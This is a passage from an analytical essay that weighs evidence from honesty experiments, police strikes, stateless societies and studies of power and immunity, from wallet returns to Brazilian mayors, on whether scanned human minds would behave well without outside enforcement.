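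Across 17,303 wallets, employees reported 40 percent of those without money and 51 percent of those with it. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tested a larger sum, $94.15. Employees in those countries reported 46 percent of the wallets without money, 61 percent of those with the smaller sum and 72 percent of those with the larger. When the researchers collected some of the wallets, over 98 percent of the money was still there.

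Glaucon claimed to be repeating what most people think about justice, and most people did expect selfishness in this study. When Cohn and colleagues surveyed 299 Americans, 64 percent predicted that reporting would fall as the money increased, and only 18 percent predicted that it would rise. Leading economists did somewhat better, but more of them got the direction wrong than right. If people generally overestimate one another's selfishness, the popularity of Glaucon's theory is poor evidence for it.

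Cohn and colleagues attribute the result to two motives. One is concern for the owner, which they tested by leaving the key out of some wallets. A key is useful only to the owner, and including one raised reporting by about 9 percentage points. The other is reluctance to see oneself as a thief. Survey respondents said keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money, but the key made no reliable difference.

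This second motive should survive an accurate scan, because it depends on what a person thinks of herself. But it protects others only from acts that feel like theft, such as emptying someone's account. A powerful emulation would have many ways to take things without feeling like a thief. For example, it might not feel like one when voting for a ruinous tax on idle land or running extra copies on computers that nobody seems to be using.

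The employees were also less free than Gyges, because they were at work, often behind a desk where the owner could come and ask for the wallet. The researchers found that cameras, witnesses and local laws on lost property did not explain why money increased reporting, so fear is an unlikely reason for the increase from 40 to 51 percent. But the experiment doesn't show how many employees would have reported any wallet at all without a job to lose. Scientific American points out that it also didn't test what passers-by do with a wallet they find on the street. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics site at the University of Texas, suggests that the assistant's apparent honesty may have prompted the employees to follow his example.

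The failures to report are just as hard to interpret. In the three countries with the larger sum, 28 percent of employees did not report a wallet with $94 in it. Theft can't explain all of these cases, because 54 percent did not report an empty wallet, which held nothing worth stealing. Many must have been busy or forgetful. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment in China in 2023 and found that many employees who never sent an email had kept the wallet safe for its owner to collect. National reporting rates ranged from 14 to 76 percent in the original study, and differences in email use may explain some of that range.

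### Whether honesty belongs to the person

In all of these experiments, some people behaved well in private. A selection board would also need the same people to behave well each time. Situationists argue that circumstances explain conduct better than stable character traits do. If they are right, the board might choose a candidate for her honesty when she is honest only in certain settings.

In a classic set of studies in the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to lie, steal, and cheat on tests, in games and on work they did at home. Children who were honest in one setting were only slightly more likely than others to be honest in another. The correlation between two measures of honesty was typically around 0.2, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one.

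In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) looked for the same thing in adults. They asked 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to the next building and record a short talk. Some were to speak about careers for seminarians, and others about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps a wounded stranger after two religious officials have passed him by. An assistant told some students that they were late, some that they were expected now, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

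Sixty-three percent of the students with time to spare offered some help, compared with 45 percent of those who were on time and 10 percent of those who were late. Several students on their way to talk about the Good Samaritan stepped over the man. Students' answers to a questionnaire about why they were religious did not predict who would stop.

The percentages come from small groups and imply that one of the ten late students helped, as did five of the eight who had time. The famous finding that the parable made no difference is weaker than it sounds, because 53 percent of the students about to discuss it helped, compared with 29 percent of the others. With 40 students, even a gap that large could be chance, so the experiment could hardly have detected a real effect of moral reflection. Darley and Batson report that some late students did not take in what they had seen until later. Others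 arrived upset, having been torn between the man in the doorway and the experimenter waiting for them, and Darley and Batson argue that "conflict, rather than callousness" can explain why they walked on.

An emulation that earns just enough to pay for its computer would always be in a hurry. It might then do very little to help others, even if the scan had faithfully preserved its good character.

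A few students in the experiment also helped too much. They would not leave the man alone even after he had said repeatedly that he was all right, and carried on with their own plans, such as taking him for coffee or telling him about Christ. Most of them had very orthodox beliefs. Only 16 students helped at all, so this is weak evidence at best, but well-meaning people with great power and fixed ideas about what others need are a familiar danger.

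### The philosophers' dispute

Citing research of this kind, the philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in 1999 that character as people ordinarily understand it may not exist, and that we wrongly attribute behavior to people's traits when their circumstances caused it. John Doris took a more moderate position in *Lack of Character* (2002). He accepted that people have stable "local" traits, such as honesty in examinations, but denied that the evidence supports broad ones, such as honesty in general.

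Critics reply that the experiments measure the wrong thing. Gopal Sreenivasan argued that a child who copies an answer may not regard it as cheating in any serious sense, so behaviour that the psychologist counts as inconsistent can be consistent by the child's own standard. Rachana Kamtekar argued that the ancient philosophers who wrote about virtue meant the ability to weigh everything a situation calls for, not a habit of performing one typical act. On this view, a late seminarian's obligation to the person waiting for him also counts. Others add that virtue was always supposed to be rare, so an experiment in which most people fail does not show that nobody has it.

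The last reply defends the idea of virtue, but it does not support the human-safety premise, which is about people in general. It would help a board that could identify the rare exceptions.

People can differ substantially in honesty even if single acts correlate weakly, just as a whole exam measures a student's ability much better than one question does. If single tests of honesty correlate at r, the total of k tests should correlate with the total of k similar tests at kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r at 0.2, ten tests would give a correlation of about 0.71, and fifty would give about 0.93. Roger Burton re-analysed the Hartshorne and May data in 1963 and found some general tendency to honesty despite the inconsistency. A board should therefore collect dozens of small observations from different parts of a candidate's life and ignore the single heroic anecdote.

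The formula applies only when the new situations resemble the old ones, and Doris would question whether they do. People's tendency to follow a pointless rule was stable over a month, but the second test closely resembled the first. A candidate's fifty observations would come from offices, hospitals and family life, and none would come from commanding a police force made up of her copies.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to choose emulations by their past record. It is less of a problem for Shulman, whose staged tests can imitate the exact job a copy will do. If circumstances determine how emulations behave, an owner who controls the circumstances can predict that behavior fairly well, at least until something unexpected happens.

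### When other people are the problem

Other people's presence can also make someone behave worse. In Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give a man a stronger electric shock each time he made a mistake in a memory test. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 participants continued to the maximum of 450 volts. They did so openly, with an authority standing behind them, and many sweated and protested while they obeyed him.

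Jerry Burger published a partial replication of Milgram's experiment in 2009. He stopped everyone at 150 volts, when the man supposedly being shocked first demands to be let out, because most of Milgram's participants who passed that point had gone on to the end. Seventy percent were ready to continue, compared with 82.5 percent in Milgram's version, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups of about 40. Elms (2009), Milgram's former assistant, questions how far this counts as a replication. The worst of Milgram's experiment came after 150 volts, and Burger could only infer what his participants would have done there.

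In one variation of Milgram's obedience experiment, the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone. Only about a fifth of participants went on to give the strongest shock, and some secretly gave weaker shocks than he had ordered. These participants behaved better with less supervision. An emulation that did not depend on an employer might likewise refuse an order that its biological original would have obeyed to avoid a scene.

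In another variation, two actors played fellow participants and refused to go on. Only 4 of the 40 real participants then continued to 450 volts. Among strangers, there is a fair chance that somebody will refuse early enough to give the others courage. A force copied from a single donor might have nobody who would refuse first.

### An afternoon and a lifetime

The most anyone could take in any of these honesty experiments was about $94. A bookkeeper might be able to steal a thousand times as much, and a lineage might be able to seize control of a country. Cohn's results make it unsafe to assume that larger sums always bring more theft, but it is equally unsafe to assume that honesty keeps increasing with the amount at stake.

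The greater difficulty is that honesty might decline too slowly to notice in a short study. Suppose people's honesty fell by half every twenty years once nobody could identify them. Over a month it would fall by about 0.3 percent, which no experiment described here could detect. An emulation running 1,000 times faster than a human brain would live through twenty years in just over a week.

The participants were also anonymous for only an hour, and spent the rest of the day among neighbours and employers who knew their names. People who have to be honest nearly all the time may find it easiest to be honest out of habit, even on the rare occasion when lying would have no consequences for them. The experiments measure how much of that habit people bring into the laboratory, but not whether it would last in a mind that was anonymous every day. Experiments in which the same players meet repeatedly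 are closer to ordinary life, but they reintroduce reputation.

These experiments support the view that decent people would stay decent more than they support the other three, at least for the early life of an emulation. Many people tell the truth about a die roll and return a stranger's money when they could safely do otherwise, so Glaucon's prediction that everyone would behave alike looks false. The results also support a modest version of the view that decency depends on constraints, though not the extreme one. Generosity seems to fall by more than half when the experimenter can't see it, and a minority of people lie as much as they can. Hanson's courts would have many such people to deal with, but none of these experiments tests whether courts could reach them.

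A better study would last for years. Researchers might recruit several hundred treasurers of clubs and charities, test their honesty with private die rolls, and then choose half at random to go without audits for five years. Anonymous donors working with the researchers would put known amounts of cash into the collection boxes, so that the amount missing could be calculated each year. Sealed codes could link the losses to the early tests without revealing anyone's name. If losses didn't rise, and the treasurers who had been honest about the die were still the honest ones in the fifth year, the case for careful selection would be much stronger. Even a slow rise in losses among people who had started out honest would be alarming, because emulated minds could live through five years in two days.

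## What happens when the police and the state stop enforcing the law

Police strikes come closer than any laboratory experiment to giving a whole population Glaucon's ring. For a few days, millions of people can see that hardly anyone is left to stop them from breaking the law. If most people behave well only because they fear arrest, most should start to behave badly during a strike.

On 19 February 2020, officers of the Military Police in Ceará, a state of nearly nine million people in north-eastern Brazil, went on strike over pay. Despite its name, the Military Police is the ordinary uniformed force that patrols the streets. Police associations claimed that about 65 percent of officers joined the strike, and the federal government sent up to 2,500 soldiers to replace them. *What happens when the police go on strike?* (Aziani, 2022) estimates from these figures that the police presence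 was down by about half until the strike ended on the night of 1 March.

Aziani estimated how many killings there would have been without the strike by fitting a forecasting model to five years of weekly figures. The model predicted 68 killings in the first week and 65 in the second. The actual numbers were 201 and 137, which were 197 and 110 percent above the forecast. The increases were 252 and 144 percent under a second model. There were 72 killings in the week before the strike and 72 in the week after it.

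The forecasts may overstate the effect, because Carnival fell in the same fortnight and its date changes from year to year. Killings also rose in Alagoas, a nearby state whose police kept working, from about 23 a week to 37. Weekly killings were 3.5 times as high as in the previous seven months in Ceará, and 1.6 times as high in Alagoas. Dividing 3.5 by 1.6 leaves an increase of about 120 percent to attribute to the strike. Aziani reports 76 to 105 percent from a similar comparison, but those figures are changes in logarithms, equivalent to increases of 114 to 184 percent.

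The size of the police cut is less certain than the number of deaths, because the state government never confirmed the 65 percent figure and strikers had a reason to exaggerate it. If fewer officers stopped work, each absence had an even larger effect.

### Why the Brazilian estimates differ

Other studies of Brazilian strikes find smaller effects. Mancha (2022), in *When the State steps down*, compared daily killings in states with and without strikes during 29 Military Police strikes since 2000 and found a 45 percent increase. Cardoso and Resende (2018), in *Police and Crime*, used monthly figures from 3,597 municipalities and 13 strikes between 2010 and 2014 and found a 16 percent increase.

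The 16 percent is an average over whole months, but the average strike lasted only a little over four days. If all the extra killings happened on strike days, the increase on those days was about 16 × 30 / 4.3, or 110 percent. That is well above Mancha's figure and close to the lower estimates for Ceará.

Cardoso and Resende's estimate may be so high because they included only large strikes that caused enough disturbance to make the news or require federal help. Mancha used a labour research institute's list, which probably included quieter strikes. The studies agree that killings go up, but all their estimates are imprecise. Mancha's 95 percent confidence interval, for example, runs from 14 to 77 percent.

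### Gangs with fewer police between them

In Mancha's data, a police strike added about 2.9 killings a day in an average state. Nearly all the additional victims were men, and nearly all died from gunshots. The estimated increase in killings at home was close to zero. Such killings are rare enough that the data can't rule out a substantial rise, but there is no sign that households in general became violent during the strikes.

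Mancha also looked at 194 strikes by the Civil Police, who investigate crimes after they happen. These strikes lasted 20 days on average and had no clear effect on killings. Killers may have had little to fear from detectives even before the strikes. Cardoso and Resende cite an official estimate that Brazil solves only about 5 percent of its homicides. Patrols probably prevented killings mainly because officers were close enough to interrupt a fight.

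Gangs had the most to gain from the absence of patrols. Mancha models two gangs that share a city's drug trade. With invented numbers, suppose the trade is worth 100 and each gang holds half. If the stronger gang attacks, it has a 70 percent chance of taking everything, and the fight costs it 10. There is also a 50 percent chance that the police intervene and cost it another 40. An attack is then worth 70 − 10 − 20 = 40, less than the 50 the gang already has, so it keeps the truce. If a police strike cuts the chance of intervention to 10 percent, an attack is worth 56, so the gang attacks. This is close to the distrust Hobbes described, because a gang that expects an attack has a reason to attack first.

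The strike in Ceará fits this model. A local gang founded in 2016 was fighting Comando Vermelho, one of Brazil's two largest gangs, for territory in Fortaleza, the state capital. In the four districts that Mancha identifies as disputed, the strike raised killings by about 56 percent of their usual level, beyond any citywide increase. People linked to crime in court records accounted for 69 percent of the additional deaths. Killings rose less during a strike at the start of 2012, when Comando Vermelho had no serious rival in the state.

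Court records show who died, though, not who killed them. Cardoso and Resende mention evidence that death squads become more active during strikes, and a death squad would choose many of the same victims. Mancha also identified the disputed districts by a rise in deaths of suspected criminals, so it is less surprising that such people died there during the strike.

The gangs had their own rules. The newer one had three councils of 13 members each, including one that judged and punished members who broke the gang's rules or fell behind with their fees. Aziani considered whether gangs might keep the peace during a police strike to win local support, and concluded that they either couldn't fully do so or used the lack of patrols to commit violence themselves. Similarly, a lineage of emulations could keep order among its own copies and still go to war with another lineage once no outside authority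 restrained them.

### Eleven American strikes

Police strikes do not always bring a crime wave. Pfuhl (1983), in *Police Strikes and Conventional Crime*, examined burglary, robbery, larceny and car theft during strikes in eleven American cities and found no significant or systematic effect on reported crime.

One explanation is that supervisors, reserves and state police covered for the strikers. A burglar who saw a patrol car would not have known that its driver usually worked at a desk. But replacements can't fully explain the difference between the American and Brazilian results, because the army or the National Guard also stood in for the police during most of the Brazilian strikes.

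Reported crime is also a poor measure during a police strike. A theft enters the statistics only if the victim reports it and an officer records it, and both are less likely when few officers are working. Killings are much harder to miss, but Pfuhl didn't study them. Cardoso and Resende also object that his comparisons didn't account for other influences on crime.

Even with these weaknesses, the American strikes are evidence against the idea that ordinary people would commit crimes as soon as the police left. If a large share of residents had started stealing, even an understaffed police force would probably have noticed.

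### Copenhagen, Boston and Montreal

Copenhagen went without its police for longer than any other city. In September 1944 the German occupiers arrested the Danish police force, and an unarmed watch corps replaced it for the rest of the occupation. The corps could do little unless it caught a criminal in the act. Robberies rose from about ten a month in 1943 to more than a hundred, and kept rising. Thefts reported to insurance companies increased at least tenfold. Courts gave much harsher sentences to the few offenders who were caught, but this did not make up for the low risk of capture.

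Copenhagen had only about ten robberies in 1939. Under occupation, robbery had already increased twelvefold by 1943, while the police were still working. Losing the police then increased it another tenfold.

Embezzlement and fraud did not noticeably increase during the seven months without police. Victims of these crimes usually know who did it as soon as they discover the loss. A Copenhagen bookkeeper who emptied the firm's account in October 1944 would still have had to face her employer the next morning, and the courts after the war. This kind of honesty depended on the employer being able to tell who took the money. If the bookkeeper had been one of a thousand identical copies, he might not have known which of them to blame.

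About 1,100 of Boston's roughly 1,500 police officers went on strike in September 1919. Within two days, petty crime turned into looting and violence, and the governor sent in the State Guard, whose gunfire killed several people. According to research that Mancha cites, tension between the working and upper classes contributed to the violence.

Montreal's police walked out for about sixteen hours on 7 October 1969. By the end of the day robbers had held up six banks, looters had broken into about a hundred shops, and two people were dead. Taxi drivers attacked the garage of a limousine company that competed with them for airport passengers. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who grew up in the city, writes in *The Blank Slate* (2002) that the day ended his teenage belief in anarchism.

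Much of the worst violence came from existing quarrels. The taxi drivers already hated the limousine company, and Fortaleza's gangs had been at war for years. The strikes gave them an opportunity to act. Predictions of how emulations would behave without law should therefore consider their disputes as well as their individual characters. Two lineages with a dispute over computers might be far more dangerous than two equally selfish lineages with nothing to fight about.

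Expectations about how long the police will be away also matter, though the evidence is mixed. Cardoso and Resende suggest that criminals hurry to act during a strike because they know the opportunity won't last. Killings in Ceará did fall in the second week, but soldiers had arrived by then. Robberies in Copenhagen kept increasing for months, so they can't have been just a rush by people who expected the police back soon. Mancha also found that killings stayed high for longer in strikes of more than eleven days.

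An emulation could experience a short gap in enforcement as a very long one. At 1,000 times human speed, the twelve days of the Ceará strike would feel like about 33 years. Many people may behave well during a strike because they expect the police to return soon, but that expectation would do little to restrain an emulation running at that speed.

### How few people it takes

In February 2017 the Military Police of Espírito Santo, a Brazilian state of about four million people, stopped patrolling. The press reported 143 killings in the first ten days. Cardoso and Resende report more than 200 for the month, 64 percent more than the year before. That implies about 120 killings in a normal February, or roughly 40 in ten days, so the rate in the first ten days was more than three times normal.

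If a different person committed each of the 143 killings, one in 28,000 residents was a killer. If three people took part in each, the figure was still only about one in 9,000. Either way, more than 99.98 percent of the population killed nobody, even while newspapers could accurately describe the state as overrun by murder.

Looting involved many more people. Cardoso and Resende report that looters emptied 300 shops. If fifty people looted each shop and nobody looted more than one, that makes 15,000 people, or about one in 270 residents. Fifty is a guess, but the real number would have to be many times higher for looters to make up a large share of the population. Some looters probably had no criminal past. During a 2014 strike in Pernambuco, another Brazilian state, residents of the town of Abreu e Lima looted shops, and some returned the goods in the following days. They may have felt ashamed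 or worried that someone had filmed them.

Crime is concentrated in a few people even when the police enforce the law. Sherman (1992), in *Attacking Crime*, reports that about 3 percent of a city's population produce over half of all arrests, which means they average about 32 times as many arrests per person as everyone else. Arrests partly reflect whom the police choose to watch, so the real difference in behaviour may be smaller. Sherman also warns that it is often impossible to identify the most dangerous people in advance, which a board choosing people to scan would have to do.

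These figures support the view that decent people would mostly stay decent, but they don't show that 99.98 percent of people would be safe without law. Nearly everyone in Espírito Santo expected the police to return, and murders could still be investigated afterwards. Many people also stayed indoors, so they had fewer chances to commit crimes or suffer them. A few days without police reveal the people who are readiest to do harm, but provide much less evidence about those who would take months or years to change.

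### Neighbours after a disaster

Disasters can also put the police out of action, often for longer than a strike does. From the 1960s onward, the sociologists Enrico Quarantelli and Russell Dynes studied how people behaved after floods, earthquakes and hurricanes, mostly in the United States. They found that looting was much rarer than the public believed, and that looters usually acted alone and in secret. Residents dug out their neighbours, took in strangers and shared food before any official help arrived. In riots, by contrast, crowds of local people looted openly and often approved of one another's thefts.

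Officials and reporters tend to expect widespread violence when law enforcement breaks down. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, they described mass murder in the Superdome, a stadium where thousands of people had taken shelter. Searchers eventually found six bodies there, none of them murder victims. Looting did take place elsewhere in the city, and the police committed serious violence. On the Danziger Bridge, officers shot six unarmed people, killing two.

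People do not always help each other after a disaster. After Hurricane Hugo wrecked the Caribbean island of St. Croix in 1989, large crowds looted its shops. Quarantelli attributed this to a combination of extreme damage, ineffective police, and great inequality and high crime before the storm.

Most disasters also make people need one another more. Someone trapped under a collapsed roof needs to be on good terms with the people next door. Police strikes leave everyone's homes and food supplies intact, which may partly explain why they bring out more looting and less mutual aid. A rich lineage with its own computers and power supply would be more like a city resident during a police strike than during a flood, because it would need nothing from its neighbours even if they were ruined.

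### Somalia's clans and Shasta County's cattle

Some societies have gone without effective government for years. Somalia's government collapsed in 1991. In *Better Off Stateless* (2007), the economist Peter Leeson compared conditions there in the late 1980s with those between 2000 and 2005, and found that 14 of 18 measures of welfare had improved. Life expectancy, for example, had risen from about 46 to 48 years.

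Before it collapsed, Somalia's government was unusually bad, since it robbed and killed many of its citizens. Leeson's comparison also leaves out most of the 1990s, including a civil war and a famine that killed more than 200,000 people. Foreign aid and money from relatives abroad probably account for some of the later improvement. Leeson makes a reasonable case that having no government can be better than having a very predatory one, but his figures don't show that Somalis would have been worse off under a decent one.

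Much of the order that remained came from customary law. If a man killed someone from another clan, his relatives owed compensation to the victim's relatives, and clan elders negotiated the amount. His relatives therefore had a strong reason to control him. The system gave much less protection to people without a powerful clan behind them, such as the Bantu farmers of the south, who lost land to armed groups. Lineages of emulated minds could adopt the same arrangement by agreeing to pay for harm done by any of their members, but a weak outsider might be unable to make them pay.

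In *Order Without Law* (1991), the legal scholar Robert Ellickson describes a gentler kind of private order in rural Shasta County, California. Cattle there often strayed onto other people's land. The law made their owners liable for the damage in some parts of the county and not in others, but residents paid little attention to the difference. Everyone agreed that a good neighbour controls his animals. When someone's cattle got out, the neighbour would usually phone the owner, perhaps feed the animals for a few days, and expect a favour in return.

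If the owner kept letting his cattle stray, his neighbours gossiped about him. If that failed, they might threaten to harm the animals. They rarely asked for money and almost never hired a lawyer. These people expected to live beside one another for decades, sharing fences and water and exchanging many small favours, so each had many chances to reward good conduct or punish bad conduct.

Ellickson's ranchers still had a sheriff they could rely on if a quarrel turned violent. Their informal system also struggled with one large rancher whose cattle kept wandering and who didn't much care what the neighbours thought. They could not shame him into changing, so even in a community famous for ignoring the law, they asked the county to make cattle owners in the area legally liable for strays.

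Emulations might have stronger ties than these ranchers, or hardly any. Two emulations that kept the same neighbours for three centuries would have good reasons to get along. A copy that exists for an hour to do one job will never see its neighbours again, so it gains nothing from doing them a favour unless it cares what happens to the rest of its lineage. An emulation that can move to another data centre in seconds has less to fear from gossip than a rancher who would have to sell his land to leave. A lineage that supplies all its own needs is like the rancher whom nobody could shame.

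### The choice of whom to copy

The few people who turned to murder in Espírito Santo remained few because a gang can't copy its members. If a lineage of emulations copied its murderous members, a few could become many. The honesty of the average person is therefore a poor guide to how a population of emulations would behave.

Suppose that 1 percent of emulations are willing to steal computing time, that nobody stops them, and that the stolen computers let their lineages double in size every month relative to the honest ones. After ten months those lineages would have grown 1,024-fold relative to the rest, and thieves would make up about 91 percent of the population, even though nobody's character had changed. The 1 percent and the monthly doubling are invented, and honest lineages would presumably fight back, but a society of emulations would have to stop theft early, while the thieves were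 a small minority.

Honest emulations could use copying too. A government that had lost half its police could start thousands of copies of a reliable officer within hours, as long as it still controlled the saved state and enough computers. The copies would be a much better substitute than 2,500 soldiers who didn't know the city. But if the original force also consisted of copies of one officer, a strike would probably not stop at 65 percent, because a reason good enough for one copy to walk out might be good enough for nearly all of them.

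## What power and legal immunity do to people

A government that replaces its striking police with thousands of copies of one reliable officer assumes that she will stay reliable when she and her copies are the whole force. Powerful people have often behaved badly, for at least three possible reasons. Ruthless people may want power more and be better at getting it. Power may let ordinary people misbehave in ways they would have earlier, given the chance. Or power may change people, so that after years in office they want things they would once have been ashamed to want.

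If powerful people behave badly because it is ruthless people who seek power, a selection board can solve most of the problem by scanning someone decent. If power mainly gives people opportunities to behave badly, the board can learn little from a candidate's past, but testers could give one of her copies the same opportunities and watch what it does. If power changes people slowly, as Yudkowsky's evolutionary story would allow, a copy could pass that test without pretending and still become corrupt later.

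Most officials chose to seek office, so their careers can't separate these explanations as well as experiments that hand out power at random.

### Leaders appointed at random

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) studied business students in Switzerland. In their first experiment, they picked 162 students at random as leaders and gave each one or three anonymous followers in the same room. Each leader made one decision about pay. The default paid the leader slightly more than each follower. The leader could keep it, give up a little to make the pay equal, or gain 50 points by taking 60 from the followers. Some leaders could also gain 150 points by taking 180.

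The researchers estimated that 39 percent of leaders with one follower and the shorter list of options took money from that follower, while 78 percent of leaders with three followers and the longer list took money.

In the second experiment, before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked all the students what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3 percent chose the option that took from followers, and the researchers told everyone the result. The leaders then made fifteen decisions. Some had one follower throughout, while others got two more followers after the fifth decision and the 150-point option after the tenth. Leaders earned $59 on average, a substantial sum for students.

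Nearly all the leaders had said beforehand that a responsible leader shouldn't take from followers. In all of the last ten decisions, 47 percent of those with little power stuck to this, compared with 19 percent of those with more power.

If extra power never makes anyone behave better, about 53 percent of these students would have broken their own rule in either role, 19 percent in neither, and 27 percent only with more power. A board that watched them all in the weaker role would reject the 53 percent and accept everyone else. Nearly 60 percent of those it accepted would break the rule once they had more power, compared with 81 percent if there were no screening.

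Leaders who scored high on a questionnaire about honesty took less at first, but Bendahan and colleagues found no sign that honesty protected them from the effect of power. They also cite a contrasting 2012 study by Katherine DeCelles and colleagues, in which people who cared little about being moral were more prone to act selfishly when they had power.

The Swiss experiments are weaker evidence about changes in character. When leaders in the second experiment got two more followers, the estimated chance that they would take money in all five decisions rose only from 20 to 25 percent. It rose to 39 percent when they got the new option, which tripled the most they could gain. Some students may have thought that 50 points wasn't worth the guilt but 150 was. With more followers, each one also lost less, 20 points instead of 60, so taking the money may have seemed less cruel. Bendahan and colleagues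 point out that leaders who raid a treasury also do very little harm to each taxpayer, and a lineage could use the same excuse for taking a little of everyone's computing time.

To show that power changes people, researchers have to measure attitudes as well as decisions. In an experiment described in the University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*, researchers told all 206 participants that they had achieved the best leadership score, but told only half that they would be the boss of a group task and control its rewards. Mead (2018) found that this raised scores for entitlement and exploitativeness among participants with high testosterone. Power had also increased taking most among the Swiss leaders with high testosterone. The experiment was too short to show whether the feeling of entitlement would fade within a week of a promotion or grow for decades.

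### Findings that did not hold up

Bendahan and colleagues based their predictions partly on earlier research, including a 2006 study by Adam Galinsky and colleagues. That study reported that people who had just recalled a time when they had power were worse at seeing things from someone else's point of view. Many Labs 3, a large project that repeated ten psychology experiments, tested one version of this claim in 2016 and could not reproduce it.

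Paul Piff and colleagues reported that people of higher social class gave less and behaved less ethically. In 2015, Martin Korndörfer and two colleagues tested the generosity claim with large surveys from several countries and found that people of higher class were more likely to donate and volunteer. Another well-known claim was that briefly standing in an expansive posture raises testosterone and makes people take more risks. Eva Ranehill and colleagues found neither effect in a 2015 study of 200 people, and one of the original researchers has since said she no longer believes the effects are real.

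Later research has also cast doubt on the most famous experiment on power. In 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned students to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison at Stanford, and stopped the experiment after six days because some guards had become cruel. Thibault Le Texier examined the archives and reported in 2019 that the staff had given the guards rules and pressed them to be tough. When Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam ran a similar study with the BBC, the guards were reluctant to use their power and the prisoners overthrew them. Evidently, people do not become tyrants as soon as they are given power.

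The Swiss experiments avoid some of these weaknesses, because the leaders controlled real money and nobody told them to be harsh. But the experiments come from one research group at one business school, so other laboratories should repeat them before anyone relies on the exact percentages.

### Who wants power

Zimbardo had recruited his students with an advertisement for a study of prison life. In 2007 Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland placed a similar advertisement, along with another that left out the word "prison". The volunteers for the prison study scored higher on aggressiveness, authoritarianism and narcissism, and lower on empathy. Dividing volunteers into groups at random doesn't correct for an advertisement that attracts unrepresentative people.

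Real jobs also attract particular kinds of people. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang (2017) gave university students in India a private die-roll test. Those who reported suspiciously high rolls were more likely to want government jobs. In Denmark, however, Sebastian Barfort and colleagues (2019) found that dishonest students preferred better-paid work in private companies. Dishonest people seem to go where they expect the most money, which is government in some countries and business in others.

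If being scanned became a route to wealth and command, it would presumably attract such people, so a board would do better to approach people who hadn't applied. Hanna and Wang also gave the die task to government nurses and found that those who cheated were more likely to be fraudulently absent from work. This is somewhat encouraging for the board because it shows that a simple test of private honesty can predict some misconduct in office, though nurses have little power.

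### Diplomats who could ignore parking tickets

Until late 2002, diplomatic immunity let United Nations diplomats in New York leave parking tickets unpaid without penalty, a small version of the impunity Glaucon's ring gave its wearer. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, counted more than 150,000 unpaid tickets from about five years, with over $18 million in fines outstanding. The most common offence was parking in a loading zone, typically in front of someone else's driveway or business.

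Kuwait's UN diplomats averaged 249 unpaid parking tickets each per year, and Egypt's averaged 141. Diplomats from Norway, Sweden, Canada and Japan had almost none, although they had the same immunity. Fisman and Miguel estimate that diplomats from a country with Norway's perceived level of corruption would commit about 80 percent fewer violations than those from a country with Nigeria's. They found a similar pattern in tickets issued at night and far from the UN, so the demands of the job don't explain it.

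A board should not choose donors by nationality, though, because the raw correlation between a country's corruption rating and its diplomats' tickets was only about 0.18. Kuwait rated as less corrupt than the average country, while diplomats from Colombia and Ecuador, which rated as more corrupt, left almost no tickets unpaid.

New York then won permission to take away the diplomatic plates of cars with several unpaid tickets, and violations fell by more than 98 percent. A credible penalty thus affected violations more than the difference between Nigerian and Norwegian norms did. Violations had also fallen earlier, after the attacks of September 2001, without any new penalty.

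Fisman and Miguel found little sign that diplomats behaved well because they feared their own governments. A search of 504 European news outlets turned up only 25 stories about the violations, and diplomats who broke the rules early in their stay did not go home sooner. They concede that this evidence is not conclusive. They also found that diplomats from countries that received American economic aid committed roughly half as many violations as comparable diplomats from other countries. They attribute this to goodwill, but a country that depends on aid also has a selfish reason not to annoy its donor.

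Violations also increased the longer diplomats stayed in New York. Fisman and Miguel describe the increase as 8.4 percent for each additional month, but their regression uses the logarithm of months, which implies a much slower rise. On that reading, a diplomat would commit about 31 percent more violations in his 24th month than in his first. The increase would be about 22 percent for diplomats from a country as corrupt as Nigeria and 63 percent for those from a country as clean as Norway, who would still commit almost no violations.

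Immunity may have slowly worn down good habits, which would be a bad sign for an emulation that no court could reach. But newcomers may instead have needed time to learn that nobody would make them pay. The faster rise among diplomats from less corrupt countries was also no longer statistically significant in a model that compared each diplomat's behavior over time, which is the most important comparison for judging whether individuals change.

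### Mayors in their last term

Illegal parking is a petty abuse, but Brazilian mayors control large sums of public money. They can serve only two terms in a row, so voters can't punish a second-term mayor at the next election. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, compared first-term and second-term mayors in 476 municipalities that the federal government had chosen by public lottery for audit. In Itapetinga, auditors found that the town had advertised contracts for school lunches only an hour before the bidding deadline. The only firm to bid in time belonged to the mayor's brother.

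Corruption took 5.5 percent of the audited money under first-term mayors, who could seek re-election, and 7.4 percent under second-term mayors, who could not. After adjusting for other differences, Ferraz and Finan estimate that first-term mayors misappropriated 27 percent less. Voting corrupt mayors out should have made the second-term group more honest, because voters had already re-elected its members. The result also held when they compared second-term mayors only with first-term mayors who went on to win re-election.

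The gap was small where there were local media or public prosecutors, who may have restrained mayors who no longer had to worry about voters. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, a later study of the same programme, notes that audits can expose mayors to prosecution and disgrace as well as defeat.

Second-term mayors may also have had more time to learn how to steal. Ferraz and Finan can't fully rule this out, but second-term mayors were more corrupt even than first-term mayors with as much political experience. Learning also wouldn't explain why local media made a difference. Incentives therefore probably explain most of the gap, without assuming that four years in office made anyone's character worse. The gap is also modest. Auditors found no corruption in over 92 percent of the money that second-term mayors handled, although those mayors still faced legal penalties for corruption.

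### One king in two countries

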